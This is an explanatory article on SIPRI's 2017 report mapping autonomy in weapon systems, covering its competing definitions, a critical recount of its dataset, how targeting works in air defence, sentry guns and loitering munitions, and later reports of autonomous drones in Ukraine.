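# SIPRI's 2017 survey of autonomy in existing weapon systems

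## The report's purpose and its definition of autonomy

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, surveys what military machines can do without a human operator. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that has studied conflict, armaments and arms control since 1966, published it in November 2017. The report covers the technology behind autonomy, the weapons and unarmed robots that already have some of it, the pressures for and against adding more, and where the research happens. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote for diplomats and campaigners and assumed no technical training.

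SIPRI aimed the report at diplomats meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its member states had been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2013 but had not agreed on a definition of the term. They held three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then created a Group of Governmental Experts to make the talks formal. SIPRI launched the report in the week of that group's first meeting in Geneva.

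In October 2017, 19 states supported the call by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Most other states had told earlier meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that they were not ready to discuss a ban because they were still working out what growing autonomy in weapons would mean. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote for these undecided states, hoping to show delegates how fast the technology was advancing and to give them concrete cases for working out where legal and ethical problems begin.

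The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the study, and the authors state that the views are theirs alone. Switzerland had its own definition under discussion at the CCW, which the report presents alongside competing ones. Boulanin, a political scientist, led the project. Verbruggen joined SIPRI as a research assistant in April 2016 and left for a doctorate in Brussels in the month the report came out.

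SIPRI began the project in February 2016. It planned four working papers, on the technology, the innovation behind it, the capabilities of existing weapons and the politics, and meant to merge them into a final report in early 2017. The first paper was Boulanin's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems: A Primer on Autonomy* (2016). Several states had asked for work on what "autonomy" means, and Boulanin promised them a "reality check". Much of the primer went into the final report almost unchanged.

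### Sense, decide, act

Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. They adapted this definition from one that Andrew Williams proposed in a 2015 NATO volume. A machine can meet it without learning or having many courses of action open to it, and they remark that achieving autonomy "is, by definition, not actually that difficult".

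Autonomy in a physical machine always combines three capabilities, which Boulanin and Verbruggen call sense, decide and act. To sense, the machine collects data through its sensors and uses software to interpret them, often by comparing them with stored patterns. Because the comparison is mathematical, the software makes different errors from those a person would make. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which image-recognition software labelled a picture of a lion as a library after a change invisible to the eye.

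A control system decides by turning the interpreted data into a course of action. The simplest kind follows if-then rules. The report's example is a landmine that detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilogrammes, though the report uses the mine only to show the form of the rule and does not class it there as an autonomous weapon. Such a rule works only where the sensors capture everything that matters, and a mine that measures only weight cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. A somewhat better control system adds a model of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's map of the floor, so that it can keep track of what its sensors cannot currently reach, but it still follows fixed rules.

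"Deliberative" control systems combine a model of the world with a goal expressed numerically, and compare possible actions by how far each would serve that goal. The report gives the example of Meteor, an air-to-air missile from the European producer MBDA. It starts with a predetermined target, calculates the quickest and most energy-efficient route, and tracks the target until it can attack. Software of this kind can handle situations its designers did not foresee, though the report stresses that it does only what its programming prescribes. Some programs also choose at random between options, which can greatly reduce the calculation needed. Because the same input can then produce different behaviour, engineers rarely use such programs in weapons or other systems whose failure could kill people.

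To act, finally, motors and other actuators drive the parts that exert force on the world, from wheels and wings to the weapon itself.

The difficulty of engineering autonomy depends on the task and the environment. A task suits a computer if it has a precise definition and a measurable result, takes few steps and doesn't require predicting what people will do. Navigation is comparatively easy in the air and under water, where obstacles are few and the physics is well understood, but much harder in a city centre. Boulanin and Verbruggen call it debatable whether anyone could, or should, put the duties of proportionality and precaution under international humanitarian law (IHL) into terms a computer can reason with. An aircraft might therefore be able to fly itself but be unable to judge whether an attack is lawful.

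### Three ways of judging autonomy

Specialists disagree about when to call a machine "autonomous". Boulanin and Verbruggen follow Paul Scharre, a co-editor of the NATO volume, in dividing these specialists' approaches into three groups, based on the human's role in command, the sophistication of the machine's decisions, and the function the machine performs.

Under the command approach, a "semi-autonomous" system needs human input at some stage of the task ("in the loop"). A "human-supervised" system works independently while a person watches and can intervene ("on the loop"). A "fully autonomous" system operates with no person able to intervene ("out of the loop"). Some machines switch between these modes depending on the mission, the surroundings and the legal limits on their use, which engineers call sliding autonomy. For these machines, the label describes how someone is operating them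 at a given moment, and the hardware may not change.

Another scale ranks machines by sophistication. An "automatic" machine, such as a robotic arm in a factory, follows a set procedure and cannot cope with uncertainty. "Automated" and "autonomous" machines can both cope with some variation, but experts disagree about how the two differ. Some regard an autonomous machine as a more complex automated one. Williams distinguishes them more sharply. He says an automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output, whereas an autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses among courses of action. He considers an autonomous system's overall activity predictable, though its individual actions may not be.

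Boulanin and Verbruggen found this scale useful in theory but hard to apply, because it is difficult to measure where a given system falls and the expert communities dispute the boundaries. Meteor, one of their own examples, could be called autonomous because its software weighs alternatives, or automated because it does so by executing rules that programmers wrote. They also quote the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, who describes a common measure that relates how far the environment can vary to the average time between failures. This measure gives a number, but only for a particular machine in a particular range of environments, so it would be of little help to a diplomat trying to define a class of weapons.

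The functional approach considers autonomy in each task a weapon performs. A weapon that selects its own targets may raise many ethical, legal or strategic problems, while one that only navigates by itself may raise few. The survey therefore describes calling a whole system autonomous as "imprecise, if not meaningless".

### The definitions in play

In the debate, states and organisations used definitions based on different approaches in this list. The table gives five of these definitions as Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded them in 2017.

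| Body | An autonomous weapon, in the 2017 record | Basis of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Once activated, selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator" | Human role in command |
| Human Rights Watch | "Out of the loop": a robot that selects targets and delivers force with no human input | Human role in command |
| United Kingdom | Understands higher-level intent and chooses a course of action without depending on human oversight | Capability of the machine |
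| International Committee of the Red Cross | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention, these being its "critical functions" | Task performed |
| Switzerland | Takes over, partly or fully, tasks that IHL governs in the use of force, notably in targeting | Task performed |

The authors admit that the grouping is "hardly ideal". The Holy See, for example, combined the degree and duration of supervision with the robot's predictability and the character of its environment.

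Some ships' guns detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves while a sailor watches and can stop them. Whether such a gun counts as autonomous depends on the definition. Under Human Rights Watch's scheme, it has a human on the loop, so it does not belong in the out-of-the-loop class. The American definition includes it because it needs no further intervention to fire. The Red Cross definition seems to include it too, as does the Swiss one, which requires only partial replacement of a human. The British definition excludes it because a gun that matches radar returns against stored criteria does not understand anyone's intent. Boulanin noted in 2016 that some states defined autonomy to cover weapons already in service, while others defined it to cover only weapons that did not yet exist. Two delegates who both opposed "autonomous weapons" could therefore be opposing entirely different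 weapons.

The British doctrine of August 2017 matches, almost word for word, the passage that Boulanin and Verbruggen quote from Williams. The 2016 primer traces the core of that wording to a British doctrine note of 2011, four years before Williams's chapter. The United Kingdom had built its definition on the approach that Boulanin and Verbruggen judged hard to apply.

The American definition has since changed only slightly. It first appeared in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which was issued in November 2012 and received only administrative amendments in May 2017. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it on 25 January 2023. As Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out, the new text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator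 as a person, so the meaning is unchanged. The definition now contains the phrase "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and it expressly covers weapons that an operator supervises.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what safeguards would apply if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' judgement over the use of force. Commenting on the pending update, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes different groups for still using competing definitions of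 "autonomous weapons". The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums have no agreed definition either.

### Why the report chose function

Boulanin and Verbruggen argue that this disagreement arose partly because the continued talk of LAWS had "trapped" states and experts in a dispute over the level at which a system becomes autonomous. In their view, the legal, ethical and operational worries concern particular tasks, so they wanted the CCW to discuss autonomy in weapon systems rather than LAWS.

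SIPRI argued against applying one label to a whole weapon, because the human's role and the sophistication of the software can differ from one function to the next. An operator may approve every shot but leave the steering to the machine. Control can also change during a mission, as an operator gains or loses the ability to cancel. The Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, had concluded in 2012 that defining levels of autonomy wasted time and money, since humans supervise every system to some degree. It observed that there were "no fully autonomous sailors, airmen, or marines" either. In 2016, Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research had urged a similar shift of focus at the CCW.

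At the launch, Boulanin went further and told SIPRI that autonomy "will never completely replace" the humans who use weapons. A survey of existing systems cannot establish that forecast. The case for studying autonomy by function does not depend on it, because autonomy already varies by function in existing weapons.

The report uses what it calls a "situated approach", which makes the function the unit of analysis. It does not offer a new legal definition of an autonomous weapon or set a point at which autonomy in a function becomes unlawful. The report describes this functional approach as compatible with the other two. In practice it depends on them, because anyone examining autonomy in targeting must still specify how closely a person supervises it and how much the software does without human input. The approach also leaves room for a definition, and the Red Cross had already written one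 based on two functions, selecting and attacking targets.

Boulanin and Verbruggen look beyond targeting, sorting autonomous functions into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines or with people) and health management, such as detecting faults or managing power. Boulanin had given two reasons for this scope in the primer. Navigation, self-repair and the ability to move in a swarm can add to a weapon's offensive power, and the image-processing software that steers a vehicle may closely resemble the software that recognises a target. The 381 systems in SIPRI's dataset include unarmed robots, because Boulanin and Verbruggen wanted a broader picture of autonomy in unmanned military systems and because armed forces could eventually arm such robots.

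## How SIPRI built its dataset and what the numbers count

Boulanin and Verbruggen gathered their evidence on existing systems in a dataset that had 381 entries in April 2017. Each entry is a model, such as the American Phalanx gun, regardless of how many copies armed forces own. A model qualified if it could perform at least one function autonomously in any of SIPRI's five areas, from mobility to health management. The dataset could therefore include both a drone that lands by itself and a gun that opens fire by itself. Because SIPRI collected only models with some autonomy, nobody can use it to calculate what share of the world's military equipment is autonomous.

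### What SIPRI collected and what it left out

SIPRI concentrated on 12 countries that it ranked among the largest arms producers: the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China. The ranking used the 2014 arms sales of the 100 largest arms companies. It leaves out Chinese firms for lack of data, but SIPRI believed at least nine of China's ten main state-owned arms conglomerates would have made the list. The dataset also includes systems from outside the 12 countries, such as the Swiss Skyguard, which has more users (35) than any other air defence system in the appendix.

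Boulanin and Verbruggen worked from open sources: industry guides, newspapers, company websites, press releases, defence publications, reports by non-governmental organisations, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system. For many systems they struggled to find or verify information, because little was public and some sources might have been biased or badly translated. A colour code in the dataset grades how reliable each entry is. In the printed appendix, one asterisk marks conflicting information and two mark a lack of sources. Boulanin and Verbruggen consider unmarked entries "reasonably trustworthy". They did not intend the dataset to be comprehensive.

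The largest omission is guided munitions, meaning missiles, bombs, shells and torpedoes that correct their own course. SIPRI writes that mapping them "would have been a study in itself" and refers readers to a 2016 dataset by the researcher Heather Roff. The survey's appendix has only a "non-representative sample" of 18, from the German V-2 rocket of 1944 to missiles still in development. The omission affects the totals for targeting, because a few guided munitions choose their own targets. An operator can give the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile an area and a type of target, and the missile then finds a target without further approval.

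SIPRI also excluded loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving into a target, if they could stay in the air for 30 minutes or less. This ruled out the American Switchblade, which can fly for ten minutes. SIPRI considered active protection systems, which defend armoured vehicles against incoming rockets, only if they physically hit the rocket.

### The totals

Of the 381 systems, 175 are armed, 195 are unarmed, and SIPRI could not establish whether the other 11 are armed. The dataset includes 221 aircraft, 90 ground systems, 68 maritime systems and two that work in more than one domain. Developers had finished 225 systems, were still working on 131 and had cancelled 11. The development status of the other 14 was unknown.

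Mobility is the most common use of autonomy. SIPRI found it in 277 of the 336 systems that can move, but 184 of those are unarmed. Most of the systems described as navigating by themselves follow coordinates that a person has entered, and Boulanin and Verbruggen call them "arguably not truly autonomous". The survey's largest count is therefore a poor guide to weapons that choose what to attack. Autonomy for intelligence appears in 56 systems, for interoperability in 55 and for health management in 42. Boulanin and Verbruggen doubted that the health management figure was representative, since sales brochures and newspapers seldom mention self-diagnosis. One system can appear under several of these headings.

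For targeting, the total is 154, and it includes any system that automates at least one step, from identifying a target to attacking it. The 154 divide as follows:

- 50 use target recognition as a decision aid, and a person decides whether to attack.
- 31 also use it as a decision aid, but SIPRI could not tell whether they can attack autonomously as well. Most are air defence systems.
- 24 are not known to carry weapons. Of these, 23 are unarmed, such as the MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone, and one is unclear.
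- 49 can attack without an operator's direct involvement.

Boulanin and Verbruggen write in a footnote to the 49 systems that open sources did not show whether these systems had automated fire control, which would let them attack without an operator's direct approval. If that were true of the 49, the count would have no basis. The footnote is probably in the wrong place, since its wording fits the 31 unclear systems much better.

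### The 49 weapons behind the headline figure

The appendix lists weapons "with autonomous engagement" by type, and its entries add up to 49. It also gives the number of countries that use each one, which makes a recount possible.

| Type | Models listed | With at least one listed user | Models without a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence systems | 19 | 17 | An American laser still in development; the French RAPID series |
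| Active protection systems | 17 | 12 | Four finished models and one in development |
| Sentry guns | 3 | 2 | South Korea's SGR-A1, already retired |
| Loitering munitions | 9 | 4 | Five cancelled projects |
| Combat drones | 1 | 0 | Britain's Taranis, still in development |
| **Total** | **49** | **35** | |

Fourteen of the 49 systems had no user in 2017. Five loitering munitions had been cancelled, including Tacit Rainbow, which the United States abandoned in 1991. SIPRI listed most entries as "development completed", but that status does not show that a weapon was in service, because SIPRI also gave it to weapons that no one bought and weapons already retired.

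Even the figure of 35 is approximate, because the report's main text and appendix differ on active protection systems. The main text describes seven models as in use and one as retired, while the appendix lists 12 with at least one user. One of those 12, Russia's Afghanit, is also listed in the appendix as unfinished. Using the main text's count of eight lowers the total to 31.

The appendix lists all three sentry guns as capable of autonomous engagement, but Boulanin and Verbruggen write in the main text that two of them, the SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech, reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes control and decides whether to fire. Removing both would reduce the 49 to 47. The third gun, the Super aEgis II, is on the list because it can fire without approval, although its manufacturer said that every customer had set it to require a person's command.

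Some omissions lower the count of 49 systems that can attack by themselves. The main text describes a fully automatic mode in the American navy's Aegis Combat System, for self-defence against anti-ship missiles, but Aegis is not among the 19 air defence systems in the appendix. If all 31 systems whose ability is unclear could also attack by themselves, the count would rise to 80.

Only four of the 49 entries have the asterisks used to mark reliability, and neither disputed sentry gun is among them. The entry for the LD2000, a Chinese air defence gun, is also unmarked, although it lists a tracking range of 3,000 kilometres. Comparable guns on the same list have ranges of 3 to 8 kilometres, so someone almost certainly entered metres in a column for kilometres.

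### How the total changes with the definition

SIPRI describes the dataset as including unmanned weapons that can autonomously search for, detect, identify, select, track or attack targets, so a weapon needs only one of these abilities to qualify. Of the 154 systems in the targeting total, 130 are armed. The Red Cross definition requires a weapon to both select and attack targets, which reduces the number to about 49. The American definition gives roughly the same result because it includes weapons that a person supervises. Human Rights Watch's out-of-the-loop class would be smaller, but nobody can calculate its size from the appendix, which does not separate supervised weapons from unsupervised ones.

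Probably no weapon in service is autonomous under the British definition, which requires a weapon to understand higher-level intent. SIPRI did not count weapons under this definition, so this is an inference from Boulanin and Verbruggen's statement that target recognition software has "no deliberative autonomy". The survey contains no evidence that any weapon in service understood what its commander wanted to achieve.

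The difference has political consequences. *Killer robots* (Donaldson, Carver and Allde, 2018), a briefing for the United Nations Association – UK, quotes the British government's position that it "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems". SIPRI's list of weapons that can attack autonomously includes Seawolf, a British air defence missile system, and Sea Viper, which Britain developed with France and Italy. Under its own definition, the government could truthfully say this while using both systems.

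### What the 89 countries have

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the survey's most quotable figure for the spread of these weapons, 89 countries, in three ways. In the chapter on existing weapons, they write that at least 89 countries have "automatic" air defence systems in their arsenals. The caption of the accompanying map also includes "semi-automatic" systems. In the conclusions, they write that the same number of countries "have deployed or are developing" systems that can acquire and engage targets autonomously, which also include active protection systems and other weapons.

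The narrower reading fits the evidence better. The chapter credits the United States with 11 automatic air defence systems and Russia with eight, but the appendix list of air defence systems with autonomous engagement has only five American entries, two of them joint projects, and three Russian ones. The list also omits the Soviet S-75 Dvina of 1957, the chapter's oldest example still in use. A chart in the chapter shows 56 air defence systems in the dataset, while the list has 19.

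The user counts support this reading. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that 63 of the 89 countries had more than one type of air defence system. Counting at least two types for each of those 63 countries and one for each of the other 26 gives a minimum of 152 users across all systems, with a country counted once for each type it has. The user counts for the 19 listed systems add up to 156, so the 89 countries could come from those systems alone only if nearly all of the 63 had exactly two types, which is unlikely.

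The 89 countries are therefore most probably those with automated air defence of any kind, including systems that need a person to approve every launch. The survey does not show how many countries had weapons that could fire without that approval, but the number was at least 35, because Skyguard alone had that many users.

### How others have quoted the figures

Some readers have misdescribed what SIPRI counted. In a briefing, Donaldson and colleagues write that SIPRI identified "at least 381 autonomous systems developed for defence purposes". SIPRI counted systems with at least one autonomous function, and more than half of them were unarmed. In the same sentence, Donaldson and colleagues correctly give the number of weapon systems as 175 but describe most of them as remote-controlled drones, which is hard to reconcile with calling them autonomous. They also cite the Red Cross definition,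 under which the relevant number would have been about 49.

Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) describes the figure of 89 differently, as SIPRI's estimate of how many states "operate air defence systems". It omits the word "automatic", so the figure is no longer about autonomy. This description is still closer to what SIPRI seems to have counted than the one in SIPRI's own conclusions.

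### Later catalogues and the missing dataset

Two researchers, Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode, have since compiled catalogues from open sources. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. They prepared it alongside *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of the lessons of air defence for the debate on autonomous weapons. Their figure of sixty is not a correction of SIPRI's 89, because they chose a different set of systems.

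Watts and Bode acknowledge three limits of such a catalogue. Many technical capabilities are secret, and they had not watched tests or operated the weapons. Public accounts of autonomy can be vague or contradictory because its definition is politically sensitive. They also did not know the rules of engagement under which soldiers use the weapons. All three limits apply to SIPRI's survey, and the Super aEgis II illustrates the third.

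Watts and Bode's second catalogue, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), examines 24 loitering munitions and accompanies their report *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). They call its entries "indicative" and say they cannot know whether armed forces have fielded the autonomous features that some of these weapons may contain. In a 2023 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Bode and Watts add that 14 of the 24 have target profiles that include people. A target profile describes what a weapon can attack, so the 14 do not necessarily pick out people by themselves.

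Both catalogues give web links for their sources, mark gaps as "No Data Available" and invite corrections. SIPRI's appendix cites only SIPRI's own dataset, which Boulanin and Verbruggen promised to put on the institute's website in November 2017. SIPRI appears never to have posted it. Neither the launch announcement nor the report's page on the institute's website eight years later mentioned a dataset. Without the dataset, outsiders cannot check the entries for more than 300 of the 381 systems or see how SIPRI graded them.

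No one seems to have updated the count either. The later studies that SIPRI lists, up to September 2025, deal mainly with law, responsibility and policy. The Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) records wingspan, payload, range and endurance but has no column for autonomy. The field has also grown beyond the 12 countries on which SIPRI concentrated. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) notes a greater presence of producers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe, and SIPRI (2026) describes autonomous weapon systems as routinely used in armed conflicts. The 2017 totals therefore cannot show how many models armed forces have today.

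## How weapons in service find and attack targets

The weapons in SIPRI's survey find their targets with automatic target recognition (ATR), software that compares sensor data with a library of stored signatures. Each signature is a set of measurements typical of one kind of target. Engineers invented ATR in the 1970s, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it still worked on the same principle in 2017. The software cannot learn new signatures once the weapon is in use. If several objects match a stored signature, it ranks them by criteria that people set in advance.

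Most of the automatic target recognition (ATR) software in SIPRI's 2017 survey recognised only large, well-defined military objects. It used simple cues, typically a tank's shape and height, a missile's speed or radio emissions, and a submarine's sound. Sentry guns were the only weapons in the survey that applied ATR to people. Their software could detect people but could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

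Automatic target recognition (ATR) works reliably in good weather against a plain background. In bad weather or cluttered surroundings, it makes many more false detections, so a weapon that is safe to use over open water may be unsafe in a town.

Even when the software matches a target correctly, it does not assess much of what a soldier has to consider before firing. It separates targets from civilian objects only by ignoring whatever does not match. It cannot tell whether a tank's crew has surrendered or whether civilians are standing beside the tank. Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of one partial exception, South Korea's retired SGR-A1 sentry gun, which could reportedly detect raised arms. Verbruggen told SIPRI at the launch that, because of the technology's limits, humans had to be the "arbiter of targeting decisions on the battlefield".

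### Air defence

Automatic air defence is older than ATR software. Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT invented the first system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Radars and fire control have improved since then, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the operating principle had not changed.

Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at short range, is a typical example. Its radar sends out radio signals and detects objects from the reflections. The control system then checks three things about each object:

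- whether it is approaching the ship
- whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path
- how fast it is moving

The gun engages only objects heading for the ship within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. An object that passes these checks is moving like a missile but may not be one, so operators of air defence systems add other safeguards. During operations, they generally update the system with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and use these to define zones where it can safely fire. Many longer-range missile systems also send an approaching aircraft a signal and wait for a coded reply. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as friendly, but one that doesn't reply is not necessarily an enemy. Short-range guns seldom have this equipment.

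When several threats appear at once, short-range guns generally engage the most imminent one first. Israel's Iron Dome, which protects wider areas against rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and may suggest letting it fall if it threatens nothing important.

Air defence systems can either require a person to approve each attack (in the loop) or attack by themselves while a person supervises and can intervene (on the loop). Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that short-range guns normally fire by themselves under supervision, because they are the last line of defence. With Iron Dome or the American Patriot, the choice depends on the threat and the circumstances. Supervisors may have little time to intervene. Britain's Rapier, for example, needs only six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile.

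People who control the launch can also misread correct data. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. According to the accounts that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, the ship's Aegis Combat System had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and emitting signals on a civilian frequency. The commanding officers were under stress and already believed it was a combat aircraft descending to attack, so they decided to fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision does not guarantee reliable use, especially if the crew lacks training or the display is too complex to read in an emergency. The case does not show that an automatic mode would have been safer, because Aegis only supplied information and people made the decision.

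### Active protection systems and sentry guns

Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles in much the same way, but they have to react too quickly for anyone to approve a shot. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker fires from at least 400 metres away, while one that needs half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from ten metres. All 17 models in the survey therefore find and attack targets by themselves, although people inside the vehicle can override the system or shut it down. Many fire explosive rounds, which can injure anyone nearby. Israel's Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza conflict, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that little was known about how such systems affect bystanders.

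Sentry guns guard borders and bases and are aimed at people. The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DODAAM, detects targets by heat and movement. It can supposedly lock on to a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. DODAAM originally designed it to do everything without an operator, including questioning and warning intruders through a speech interface. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave it three modes, with a person in, on or out of the loop. DODAAM says all its customers use the in-the-loop mode, in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. The customers reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the gun to protect air bases and other sites. The other two modes are still available, and experts disagree about whether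 using the gun without supervision could be lawful.

### Guided munitions

Most guided munitions use autonomy only to reach a target that a person has already assigned. Missile engineers sometimes call these weapons "autonomous" because they find the target without further help.

Operators give a few missiles an area and a type of target rather than a specific target. Boulanin and Verbruggen name Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, Norway's Naval Strike Missile and its Joint Strike Missile variant, and the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. They report that only Brimstone was operational with this ability in 2017.

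Before launching a Brimstone missile, an operator has to judge whether an attack in the chosen area might hit friendly forces, civilians or civilian objects, and program the missile accordingly. The missile flies to the area, searches it by radar for armoured vehicles and rejects objects that do not match, reportedly including buses, cars and buildings. Several missiles fired together can coordinate so that they do not all hit the same vehicle. An operator can also guide the missile with a laser. Without laser guidance, protecting civilians depends heavily on what the operator knew before launch and on how much the situation has changed by the time the missile arrives.

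The Norwegian missiles identify ships by comparing infrared images with models that operators build from photographs. Their manufacturer, Kongsberg, says the probability of accidentally attacking a civilian ship is close to zero. The survey's only source for this claim is a company presentation, which is not evidence of how the missiles perform in combat.

### Loitering munitions

Israel developed the Harpy, one of the first loitering munitions, after its 1982 war in Lebanon. The Harpy is designed to destroy enemy air-defence radars. A crew launches it from a canister on a truck, and it follows satellite coordinates or a programmed route to the area where it is allowed to attack. There it turns on a seeker that searches for radio frequencies its operators have specified. If it detects one, it homes in on the signal and dives into the radar. A later model, the Harpy NG, can move on to secondary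 targets if it does not find its priority targets. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find nothing to attack.

Watts and Bode's catalogue of loitering munitions lists the Harpy with a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours. Hours may therefore pass between the last human decision and the attack. Radars suit this kind of search because they emit signals that identify them, but the seeker does not detect people or objects near them.

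SIPRI identified only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets by themselves after launch, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. The Harpy always works autonomously, while the others also have what Boulanin and Verbruggen call a human-in-the-loop mode. They found that operators seemed to reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. In the human-in-the-loop mode, the munition searches with cameras while an operator supervises and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. This seems closer to supervising attacks than to approving each one, so "human-in-the-loop" may overstate the operator's role. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop in this mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

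The United States, Britain and Germany all began developing loitering munitions with fully autonomous attack modes, such as the American LOCAAS, the British BLADE and the German Taifun. None got beyond research and development. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the programmes were cancelled because of cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting, which they consider a key reason. Their only specific example is the US Air Force, which was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. They give no comparable evidence about the British and German decisions, so the controversy may have mattered less there.

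Producers have since built on the Harpy's method of attack. In 2019 Israel Aerospace Industries unveiled the Mini Harpy, which can reportedly attack a transmitting radar by itself but needs an operator to guide it against targets that emit no signal. Taiwan has developed the Chien Hsiang, which has a range of 1,000 kilometres, and planned to have 104 by 2025. Watts and Bode cite analysts who think it may be able to attack without a person's approval.

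Most newer loitering munitions are designed mainly to attack soldiers and unarmoured vehicles. This is the main purpose of 13 of the 24 in the 2023 catalogue, while only three are mainly for attacking radars. Manufacturers market several of the 24 for fighting in cities, where clutter makes target recognition least reliable. Most are said to require an operator to authorise each strike. Bode and Watts point out in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that companies may exaggerate autonomy in their marketing and play it down before bodies such as the UN. They also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who says that the autonomy on offer is often just the ability to steer towards a target that a person has identified.

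The Turkish Kargu-2 illustrates the gap between advertising and proven use. PAX's *Slippery Slope* (2021) quotes the manufacturer, STM, saying that the Kargu can "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". But a person who enters the coordinates has already chosen where to strike. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts suggested that Kargu-2s might have attacked forces allied with the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar without immediate human supervision. Bode and Watts warn in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that such reports are extremely difficult to verify.

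### Machine learning in targeting

Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that machine learning in weapons had not gone beyond experimental research. Machine learning software learns from examples to recognise a target, so programmers do not have to specify every feature. Developers were held back by a lack of data showing targets against different backgrounds and in different weather, and much of the existing data was secret. They also had difficulty predicting how the software would react to something very different from its training examples. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought armed forces were unlikely to deploy it soon unless engineers found better ways to verify its behaviour.

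Six years after SIPRI's survey, Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions they studied, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3.

The war in Ukraine has since eased the shortage of data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train AI for drones. The footage comes from one war, so a weapon trained on it could still meet conditions that the footage does not include.

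Drones in the war have used machine vision at scale to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. AI can also help operators find targets. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report on Ukraine's forces by Vasyl Martyshchenko, a user says the AI detects a target a kilometre away and marks it with a square, even when the user cannot see it. In both cases a person still decides what to attack.

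Russia appears to have gone further in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded at a petrol station there and killed three people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these were the first civilian deaths Ukraine has attributed to an experimental Russian autonomous targeting system.

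Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, where the drone picks its final target, such as a propane tank. According to Meduza, their evidence is that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. The drones also contained small Nvidia computers with stored images of the terrain for navigation. Ukrainian experts examined the code and said it showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. The computers cost a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that they are not on sale in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets.

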